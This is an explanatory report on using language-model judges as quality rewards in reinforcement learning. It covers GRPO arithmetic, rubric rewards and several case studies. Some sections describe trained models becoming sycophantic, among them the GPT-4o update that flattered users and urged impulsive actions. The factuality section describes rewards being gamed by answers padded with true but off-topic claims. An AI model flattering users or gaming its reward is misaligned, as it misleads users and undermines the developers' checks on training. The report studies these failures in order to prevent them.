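# Using a language-model judge as a reward to preserve response quality while training a narrow behaviour

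## What is a language-model judge, and how does its verdict become a reward?

A language-model judge, or LLM judge, is a large language model that grades another language model's answers. It receives a question, an answer and grading instructions, and outputs a verdict, such as a score from 1 to 10. Developers use judges to compare finished chatbots because human graders are slow and expensive. They also use judges in training, where the verdict serves as a numerical reward and the training algorithm adjusts the answering model to increase it.

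A judge is useful when a developer wants to change one narrow behaviour in a model without making its answers worse in other ways. The behaviour might be stating fewer falsehoods, keeping to a formal tone or writing more briefly. A reward for that behaviour alone doesn't score anything else about the answer. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the extreme case for harmlessness, an assistant that is harmless but useless because it replies "I don't know" to every question. To prevent this kind of problem, developers often add a second reward based on a judge's grade of the whole answer.

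### One step of training

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and each answer sampled from it during training a rollout.

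Each training step begins with a prompt from the training set, for which the policy generates several rollouts. A reward function, which may be a few lines of code or a judge, gives each rollout a number. The update then changes the policy's parameters to make the tokens of high-reward rollouts more probable after that prompt and the tokens of low-reward rollouts less probable. The loop includes no reference answers, so the policy learns only from the rewards on its own rollouts. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces a family of algorithms to the same aim, maximizing the average reward of the policy's own rollouts. The algorithms differ in how they sample the rollouts and how they turn rewards into weights on the update.

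A raw reward means little by itself: 0.6 may be poor on an easy prompt and excellent on a hard one. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), deals with this by training a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and measures each rollout against the others for the same prompt. If a group of $G$ rollouts has rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

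$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

For example, four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean reward of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of about 0.433. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives about +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others. GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it. The update therefore pushes up the probability of every token in the first answer, including those in any weak sentence, and pushes down the probability of every token in the other three. A clipping rule removes the benefit of moving any token's probability very far in a single update.

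If the judge gives all four rollouts the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 give exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a difference of 0.01 in the judge's scores has as much effect as a difference of 1. Some recent work omits the division. The five training runs on an NVIDIA model in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) only subtract the group mean. With that method, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give advantages of +0.75 for the first rollout and −0.25 for each of the others, while rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 give +0.0075 and −0.0025.

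Many versions of the loop also include a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The algorithm then maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

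where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. To estimate the divergence, one takes the tokens that the policy wrote and averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for them. A token to which the policy gives probability 0.6 and the reference model 0.3 contributes $\ln 2$, about 0.69; a token with unchanged probability contributes nothing. The penalty is blind to quality, since an improvement costs as much as a deterioration when the probabilities shift by the same amount.

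The penalty coefficient $\beta$ varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04, while *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which trains with rubric-based judging, set it to 0.001. The Nemotron 3.5 runs and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omit the penalty.

### What the judge returns

The training loop needs one number per rollout, but judges give verdicts in several forms. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguished three: a score for a single answer, a choice between two answers, and a grade given with a reference solution. Grading against a rubric, a written list of criteria, has since become a fourth.

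The simplest is the score. A prompt for a judge of general quality can be as short as this invented one:

```
Grade an assistant's answer to a user's question.
Consider the answer as a whole. Does it deal with the
question, cover what matters and read clearly?
Do not give credit for length alone.
```

The question is: {question}
The answer is: {answer}

Write a whole number from 1 (useless) to 10 (excellent),
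then one sentence of explanation, and nothing else.
```

A program fills the slots in braces, sends the text to the judge and extracts the number from the reply. Suppose four rollouts score 8, 6, 6 and 4. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 9 puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, as 0.78, 0.56, 0.56 and 0.33, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The rescaling does not change those advantages, because it shrinks the standard deviation and the distances from the mean by the same factor. It matters when the judge's score is added to another reward.

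A judge often gives similar answers the same whole-number score, and the two middle rollouts here would give the policy no training signal. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gets a finer signal from a scale of 0 to 9 by using the probability $p(x)$ that the judge assigns to each score $x$. The reward is the expected score, $s = \sum_x x\,p(x)$. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 8 gets a reward of 7.4, and an answer with 0.9 on 7 and 0.1 on 8 gets 7.1, whereas both would get 7 if the reward were the most likely score.

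If a trusted reference answer exists, the judge can receive it along with the rollout and check whether the two agree. A yes becomes a reward of 1 and a no becomes 0. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also describes graded versions, in which the judge gives credit for partial agreement. The judge can also use a reference answer to help it assign an ordinary score. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), the judge is a fixed 14-billion-parameter model that receives the prompt, the rollout and the reference answer and returns a grade from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1.

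A comparison yields only a winner, so a numerical reward has to be computed from several comparisons. One way is to compare every pair of rollouts in a group and reward each rollout by its share of wins. A group of $G$ rollouts contains $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, which is 28 for eight rollouts and 120 for sixteen. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, and running each pair in both orders to cancel this bias doubles the number of comparisons. *MatrixReward* (2026) has the judge pick a separate winner on each criterion of a rubric and allows ties, so each call provides more information. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA training report, the judge also compares all pairs, but for each pair it writes out the strengths and weaknesses, scores both answers for helpfulness and then ranks them.

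A rubric breaks quality into criteria that a judge can check one by one. For a question about a drug, one criterion might be that the answer names the main side effect. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which contains the question, the response and a numbered list of criteria and requests true or false for each, with a one-sentence reason. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn such verdicts into a reward by a weighted average:

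$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfalls", which they phrased as errors that the answer avoids, got 0.9. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This variant did best overall in their experiments, but the rating doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria.

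Whatever the format, GRPO needs scores to differ within a group, which ordinary grading does not require. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes this its first design rule, stating that rewards should vary whenever the answers differ in quality. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect by training two small policies on medical and scientific questions, with eight rollouts per prompt. They used two judges, and had each mark every criterion either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. The finer scale produced fewer tied pairs in all eight settings, and the policies trained with it had the higher average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the stronger judge.

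Measured by agreement with a majority vote of three larger models, that stronger judge was less accurate when it gave 0-to-10 verdicts than when it gave true-or-false ones. The advantage of ratings is only probable, because several of the gaps in test score are smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Still, the finding suggests that a judge's accuracy on single verdicts does not fully predict how well it will work as a reward. Zhang and colleagues also found that judges that gave the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. They suspect that when a weak judge explains first, a mistaken explanation leads it to a wrong verdict.

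### From human ratings to judges

The idea of learning a reward from people's verdicts predates chatbots. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed it for simulated robots and video games in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). People picked the better of two short clips, and a neural network, called the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The reward model then scored the agent's behaviour during training. *B-Pref* (2021) explains that the model assigns each clip a total reward, and the more one clip's total exceeds the other's, the more likely the model predicts a person is to prefer it. In the 2017 work, five thousand labels took about five hours of human work, which would cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage.

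OpenAI applied the recipe to a general-purpose language model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine model outputs per prompt. A reward model was trained on the rankings to score any answer with a single number, and PPO trained the policy to raise that score. OpenAI added a KL penalty on each token to limit over-optimization of the reward model. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, its starting model, 85% of the time.

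Later that year, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced part of the human labour with a feedback model. The model received a conversation, two possible responses and a principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful response. The probabilities it assigned to the two responses became the training label. The team combined 182,831 of these comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained one reward model on both sets. The feedback model's verdicts therefore affected the policy only through the reward model. This was an early approach similar to the method in this report, but with the roles reversed, since AI feedback taught the narrower behaviour and human feedback kept the answers helpful.

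A 2023 study of evaluation by Zheng and colleagues gave the language-model judge its name and much of its credibility. GPT-4, prompted as a judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. The study also documented several biases, including one toward long answers. Two years later, Gunjal and colleagues used a judge's rubric verdicts directly as the reward in GRPO, with sixteen rollouts per prompt and no separate reward model. The policy trained with their best rubric variant scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, than one trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 score.

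By 2026, direct judging had reached the training of large open models. For tasks that no program can check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces conventional reward models with rubrics and a generative reward model, a language model that writes out an evaluation before it gives a score. The policy itself is the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. The method still uses a small amount of human annotation. Elsewhere the judge is often a frozen copy of the starting policy, as in *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). *PaperGym* (2026), which trains models to write research plans, does the same for all but its 1.7-billion-parameter model, which scored its own answers unreliably, so a 4-billion-parameter model judges them instead.

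### The whole reward, or a guard beside it

In much of this work, the judge supplies the entire reward, so its scores define what the policy is trained to do. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, for example, trained policies on about 117,000 instructions with a judge's score as the training signal. Running the judge also takes a large share of the compute, because every rollout needs a verdict. By default, that project used four eight-processor machines to train the policy and another four to run the judge.

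A judge can also be used alongside another reward. The target reward scores the narrow behaviour that the developer wants to train, and the judge provides a quality reward that scores the answer as a whole. The target reward may come from a program, a fact-checking system or a second judge. In *PaperGym*, one judge grades each research plan twice, once against criteria written for that particular question and once against seven general ones, such as whether the plan is detailed, well justified and free of overlooked flaws. The two scores have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in the reward.

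A purer example is the bonus for short responses that NVIDIA's engineers added while training *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Responses had been growing rapidly longer, mostly in the reasoning before the final answer, and the judge did not grade that reasoning. To discourage responses that were short but bad, the engineers gave part of the bonus only to rollouts whose quality score exceeded a threshold within their group. Judges are also used alongside rewards that a program can verify. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that checking the final answer does not assess the reasoning behind it, and cites work in which a mixture of verified and rubric rewards beat either alone.

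A judge that supplies the whole reward has to rank answers well at every level of quality, because the policy has no other training signal. A judge that only guards quality alongside a target reward can be cruder, but it must catch the particular damage that the target reward doesn't penalise. For example, if the target is factual accuracy, two rollouts with no errors both get full marks, even if one answers the question fully and the other says almost nothing. If the judge also gives each of them an 8, nothing in the training favours the useful answer.

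## Why does rewarding one behaviour change the rest of the answer?

A reward for one behaviour can change the rest of the answer in three ways. It leaves most of the answer unscored, so the policy can raise its score by giving up quality. It reinforces any feature that tends to occur in high-scoring rollouts, including features the developer never considered. Finally, habits that the policy learns on some prompts appear on others, because a single set of parameters produces every answer.

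### What the reward leaves out

Suppose a developer wants shorter answers and rewards the policy for each word it cuts. Tightening every sentence of a 200-word answer might bring it down to 150 words with nothing lost. Dropping the caveats and the last step of the explanation might bring it down to 120, and this incomplete answer would get the higher reward. It may also be easier to find, because a policy that often stops early but seldom writes tight prose will sample many more incomplete answers than tight ones.

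When the reward leaves out quality, answers lose the most quality if it competes with the target behaviour, which happens often. Rewarding brevity can discourage caveats because they add words, rewarding friendliness can discourage firm corrections because they sound less friendly, and rewarding accuracy can discourage extra claims because each one could be wrong. Without such a conflict, for example if the shortest rollouts were as complete as the others, the updates would have no systematic effect on completeness, though it could still drift because nothing in the reward would restore it.

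Training a model to behave better can make it lose other abilities, a loss often called the "alignment tax". OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper used the term for falling scores on public tests of skills such as reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI reduced the losses by also training the model on its original training text during reinforcement learning.

### Why a trait spreads

A trait here means any recognisable feature of an answer, such as an apology, a bulleted list or a missing example. Whether GRPO makes a trait more common depends on the advantages of the rollouts that show it.

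Within a group of rollouts for a single prompt, the update raises or lowers each rollout's probability in proportion to its advantage. The total push on the trait is therefore the sum of the advantages of the rollouts that show it. If that sum is positive, the trait becomes more common. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the sum is positive when the rollouts that show the trait have a higher average reward than the rest, and the total push on the other rollouts is equal and opposite.

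To see what the sum depends on, take the version of the advantage that only subtracts the group mean. The mean reward is $p\,\bar r_1 + (1-p)\,\bar r_0$, so rollouts with the trait have an average advantage of

$$\bar r_1 - \big[p\,\bar r_1 + (1-p)\,\bar r_0\big] = (1-p)(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

They make up a share $p$ of the group. Averaged over the whole group, the push on the trait is therefore

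$$p(1-p)(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

The push on a trait is its covariance with the reward, which measures how much the two vary together. Dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation changes the size of the push but not its direction.

For example, suppose the target reward scores formality from 0 to 1, and the trait is leaving out a concrete example. Three of eight rollouts leave it out:

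| Rollout | Gives an example | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.9 | +0.35 |
| 2 | no | 0.8 | +0.25 |
| 3 | no | 0.4 | −0.15 |
| 4 | yes | 0.7 | +0.15 |
| 5 | yes | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| 6 | yes | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| 7 | yes | 0.4 | −0.15 |
| 8 | yes | 0.2 | −0.35 |

The rollouts without an example have an average reward of 0.70 and an average advantage of +0.15, while the others average 0.46 and −0.09. The push on the trait is the summed advantage of the rollouts without an example, 0.45, divided by the 8 rollouts, or about 0.056. The reward doesn't check for examples, and the update discourages rollout 3 and encourages rollout 4, but overall the update makes answers without examples more common.

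Suppose these eight answers are the only possible ones and are equally likely at first. Suppose also that each update multiplies an answer's probability by $e$ raised to its advantage, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The share of answers without an example rises from 37.5% to 43.5% after one update and to 88% after ten. A real update changes parameters that all answers share, so the shift can be larger or smaller.

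Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, a trait gets no push if it appears in none or all of the rollouts. With a reward gap of 0.24, a trait in 1% of rollouts gets a push of 0.0024, while a trait in half of them gets 0.06, about 25 times as much. A trait can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

Adding two rewards also adds their gaps, so a quality reward must score answers without an example more than 0.24 lower on average to make the trait decline. If the judge scores them 0.3 lower, the combined gap is 0.24 − 0.30, or −0.06, and the trait declines. If the judge scores them only 0.1 lower, the combined gap is +0.14 and the trait keeps spreading, though more slowly.

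*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers are mainly concerned with misaligned traits, because developers who know which pressure makes one spread can deal with the cause. They verified the framework empirically across several reinforcement learning pipelines, and they see it as a way to test the qualitative arguments that still dominate discussion of why traits spread.

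### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong, is one of the most studied of these traits. A popular explanation is that it comes from human feedback. People like answers that agree with them, so a reward model trained on their choices gives agreement a higher score, and training with that reward makes the language model agree more often.

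Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turned this explanation into a theorem. They studied training with a KL penalty, whose coefficient is again $\beta$. The policy that maximises this objective takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales. If $t$ is 1 for answers that agree with a user's false belief and 0 for the rest, the rate of agreement changes by

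$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(t,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathrm{mean}\big(e^{r/\beta}\big)}$$

with the covariance and the mean taken over the reference model's answers. When the penalty is strong, this is close to $\mathrm{Cov}(t, r)/\beta$, the same covariance as in the group of eight. Agreement then grows if agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

When the penalty is weak, a developer who compares only average rewards can get the direction of the change wrong, because the exponential gives great weight to the highest rewards. Suppose half of the reference model's answers correct the user, and each of these gets a reward of 0.2. The other half agree with the user, and nine in ten of these get 0 while one in ten gets 1, so their average reward is lower, at 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the rate of agreement falls slightly, from 50% to 49%. With $\beta = 0.2$, it rises to 85%, because the few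 agreeing answers with a reward of 1 get most of the weight.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The team then sampled several ordinary answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from a larger sample made the kept answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

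The reward models preferred the correction in most cases. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show that preference training makes a model more sycophantic overall, since the effects on different prompts can cancel out. The size of the effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees with users.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The main stages were pretraining on ordinary text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and training on preferences. Three benchmarks measured whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, adopts the user's opinions, and validates users who ask for personal advice.

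Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the sycophancy score after fine-tuning on examples was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning often made a much larger difference. For example, it raised SmolLM3's score on the advice benchmark from 41.2% to 76.6%. But all three models abandoned correct answers less often after fine-tuning than before.

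The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The theorem shows when a reward increases sycophancy, while Yang and colleagues measured the net effect of particular training recipes. Those recipes also used direct preference methods, which train the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, so the results may not apply to training with one. Shapira and colleagues did find more sycophancy in a model trained with PPO on a learned reward than in its fine-tuned predecessor. Most plausibly, much of the sycophancy comes from earlier training stages, and a later reward increases or reduces it depending on which answers score well. If the reference model is already sycophantic, a trained model can match it and still give poor answers.

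After preference training, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, as in mathematics. Over this stage, the share of cases in which OLMo 3 adopted the user's opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, one of the largest later increases. Checking a mathematical answer doesn't reward independence from the user's opinions, so this may be an unscored behaviour getting worse. The evidence is weak, because the study didn't isolate the cause and the other five scores changed by between −1.1 and +4.1 points.

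### GPT-4o and the weight of the main reward

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This became a public problem for OpenAI, which started withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data and adjustments to memory and the use of user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had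 been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose the primary reward scores flattering answers 0.3 lower than honest ones on average, and the feedback reward scores them 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined gap is −0.24 + 0.10, or −0.14, and flattery declines. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is −0.18 + 0.20, or +0.02, and flattery grows. The primary reward still scores flattery 0.3 lower, but its weight is now too small to offset the feedback reward. A quality reward can lose its effect in the same way when a developer adds another term to the total.

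OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it didn't publish a comparison of training runs with and without the new reward. It is more definite about why testing missed the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the positive test results, and later said this was the wrong decision.

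After releasing the model, OpenAI needed a weekend of monitoring to see the problem. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began rolling back fully to the earlier version. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter statement on the episode, adds that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects.

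### How a habit spread from one personality to the others

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest published case of a trait spreading beyond the prompts on which a developer rewarded it. The company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, some users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for the investigation to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The absolute numbers did not seem alarming, so OpenAI did not pursue it further until GPT-5.4 produced a larger increase.

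This time OpenAI found that goblin mentions were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt included instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so mentions per response were almost 80 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

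The system prompt explained part of the difference. To look for other causes, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to rollouts with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Such a gap in reward between answers to the same prompt is the condition for a trait to spread. OpenAI doesn't say whether an LLM judge, a conventional reward model or some other grader produced the scores.

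OpenAI applied this reward only to rollouts with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. Shared parameters could produce this pattern. If training raises the log-odds of a rare word by the same amount on every prompt, the word's probability grows by about the same factor on each. For example, it might rise from 2% to 4% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.05% to 0.1% without it.

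The habit also spread through reuse of the model's own answers. OpenAI uses some rollouts as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, so when a word becomes more common in rollouts, it also appears more often in those examples, and training on them makes the model even more likely to use it. OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". It did not report how much of the spread came from each route.

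To fix the problem, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered training data that contained them. These steps came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

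The goblins did little harm, but they show the limits of using a quality judge as a safeguard. The company notes that a single "little goblin" can be harmless or even charming, so a judge that grades one answer at a time may not mark it down. The problem is how often the word appears across many answers. The reward also affected answers to prompts its designers never meant it to cover, and a quality judge that ran only alongside the Nerdy reward would not have graded those answers.

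### Warmth and accuracy

Training a model to change its style can also reduce its accuracy when no reward is involved. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style, with the aim of keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging in size from an 8-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o.

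The warm models made more factual errors than the originals. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, and all of these figures are below the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

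Several checks suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. Warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length still left an average effect of 6.99 points. When the team fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may still have differed in ways other than warmth.

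Their explanation is that people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, so warm language and accommodating behaviour tend to occur together in the text models learn from. A model that learns to produce more of one may then produce more of the other, even if the training examples change only the style. This resembles how a trait spreads when it occurs together with reward, except that here the two features occurred together in the original training data rather than in the rollouts.

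Despite these losses, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. The damage was greatest where warmth and accuracy conflict, such as when an unhappy user says something false and a correction might seem unkind. A quality judge can penalise that damage only if the training set includes such prompts and the judge can tell that the comforting answer is wrong.

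## Can a quality judge keep answers useful while a model is trained to be accurate?

Training a model for accuracy can make its answers less useful, because the safest way to avoid false statements is to say very little, or to say true things that nobody asked about. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at Meta, tested whether a judge prevents this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with several rewards, some of which included a judge's verdict. When the reward covered accuracy alone, the share of true claims rose sharply, but a separate evaluator preferred the untrained model's answers. Adding the judge's verdict kept almost all of the gain in accuracy, and the evaluator then slightly preferred the trained model's answers. A much smaller attempt to reproduce the work in October 2026 found little gain in accuracy and no benefit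 from the judge.

### A reward with three terms

A factual answer of several paragraphs has no single correct version to compare it with, so Chen and colleagues used VeriScore to score answers claim by claim. A language model splits an answer into short factual claims, a web search collects evidence on each one, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it. The original program takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training. The team's version processes the claims in parallel and takes less than five seconds, using 32 GPUs dedicated to checking.

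If VeriScore finds $T$ claims in a rollout and evidence for $F$ of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J$$

The first term is precision, the share of claims that are supported, with 1 added to the denominator. This avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It also lowers the score of very short answers, so one supported claim out of one gets 1/2, while 30 out of 30 get 30/31. The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each extra supported claim worth less than the one before. In the third term, $J$ is 1 if a judge prefers the rollout to the reference model's answer and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and of the judge. A rollout that doesn't separate its reasoning from its answer in the required format gets −1 instead.

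The judge is the reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Given the question and the rollout in a single prompt, it writes its own answer and then decides which of the two is better. It is told not to check facts, which VeriScore already covers, and not to let length influence the verdict. Using a single prompt avoids running a separate copy of the model to produce reference answers. But the judge reads the rollout before writing its own answer and may borrow from it, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

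Chen and colleagues added this term because of answers they saw in early experiments. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law instead. VeriScore only checks whether claims are true, so this answer scored well on both precision and detail. In the extreme case, a model could recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question and still get a high score.

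Three invented answers to one question show what each term does. The short answer makes five claims, all true. The long, relevant answer makes 40 claims, 32 of them true, and is the only one the judge prefers to the reference answer. The off-topic answer also makes 40 claims, 38 of them true. The judge's weight $\mu$ is 0.1 wherever the reward includes the judge, and the logarithms are natural.

| Answer | Precision only | Precision and judge | All three, λ = 0.01 | All three, λ = 0.1 |
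|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Long, relevant | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.23 |
| Long, off-topic | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.29 |

For the long, relevant answer with $\lambda = 0.01$, the three terms are 32/41 ≈ 0.78, 0.01 × ln 33 ≈ 0.035, and 0.1 for the judge's verdict. This answer scores below the short one on precision alone, but the judge's bonus puts it ahead. The off-topic answer still scores highest in every column because its lead in precision is about 0.15 and the bonus is only 0.1. At this weight, the bonus can change which of two rollouts scores higher only if their other rewards differ by less than 0.1.

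### With and without the judge

Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues had the model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 synthetic questions, then fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. They then ran GRPO on about 4,000 other questions, with four rollouts per question, and computed advantages by only subtracting the group mean from each reward. They evaluated the model on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. They counted claims with the original VeriScore program and used GPT-4o, which had no part in training, to compare each answer with the reference model's.

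| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
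| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When only precision was rewarded, supported claims per answer rose and unsupported claims fell by more than half, so the answers did not shrink to a few safe facts. The 1 in the denominator may have helped prevent this, since it favours longer answers when precision is equal. The win rate still fell to 43.5%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to facts that were less relevant to the question.

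Adding the detail term improved both precision and the number of supported claims but gave the lowest win rate, 36.9%. The team examined the answers and found more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question, like the facts about immigration law. A developer who looked only at the factuality scores would have chosen this model.

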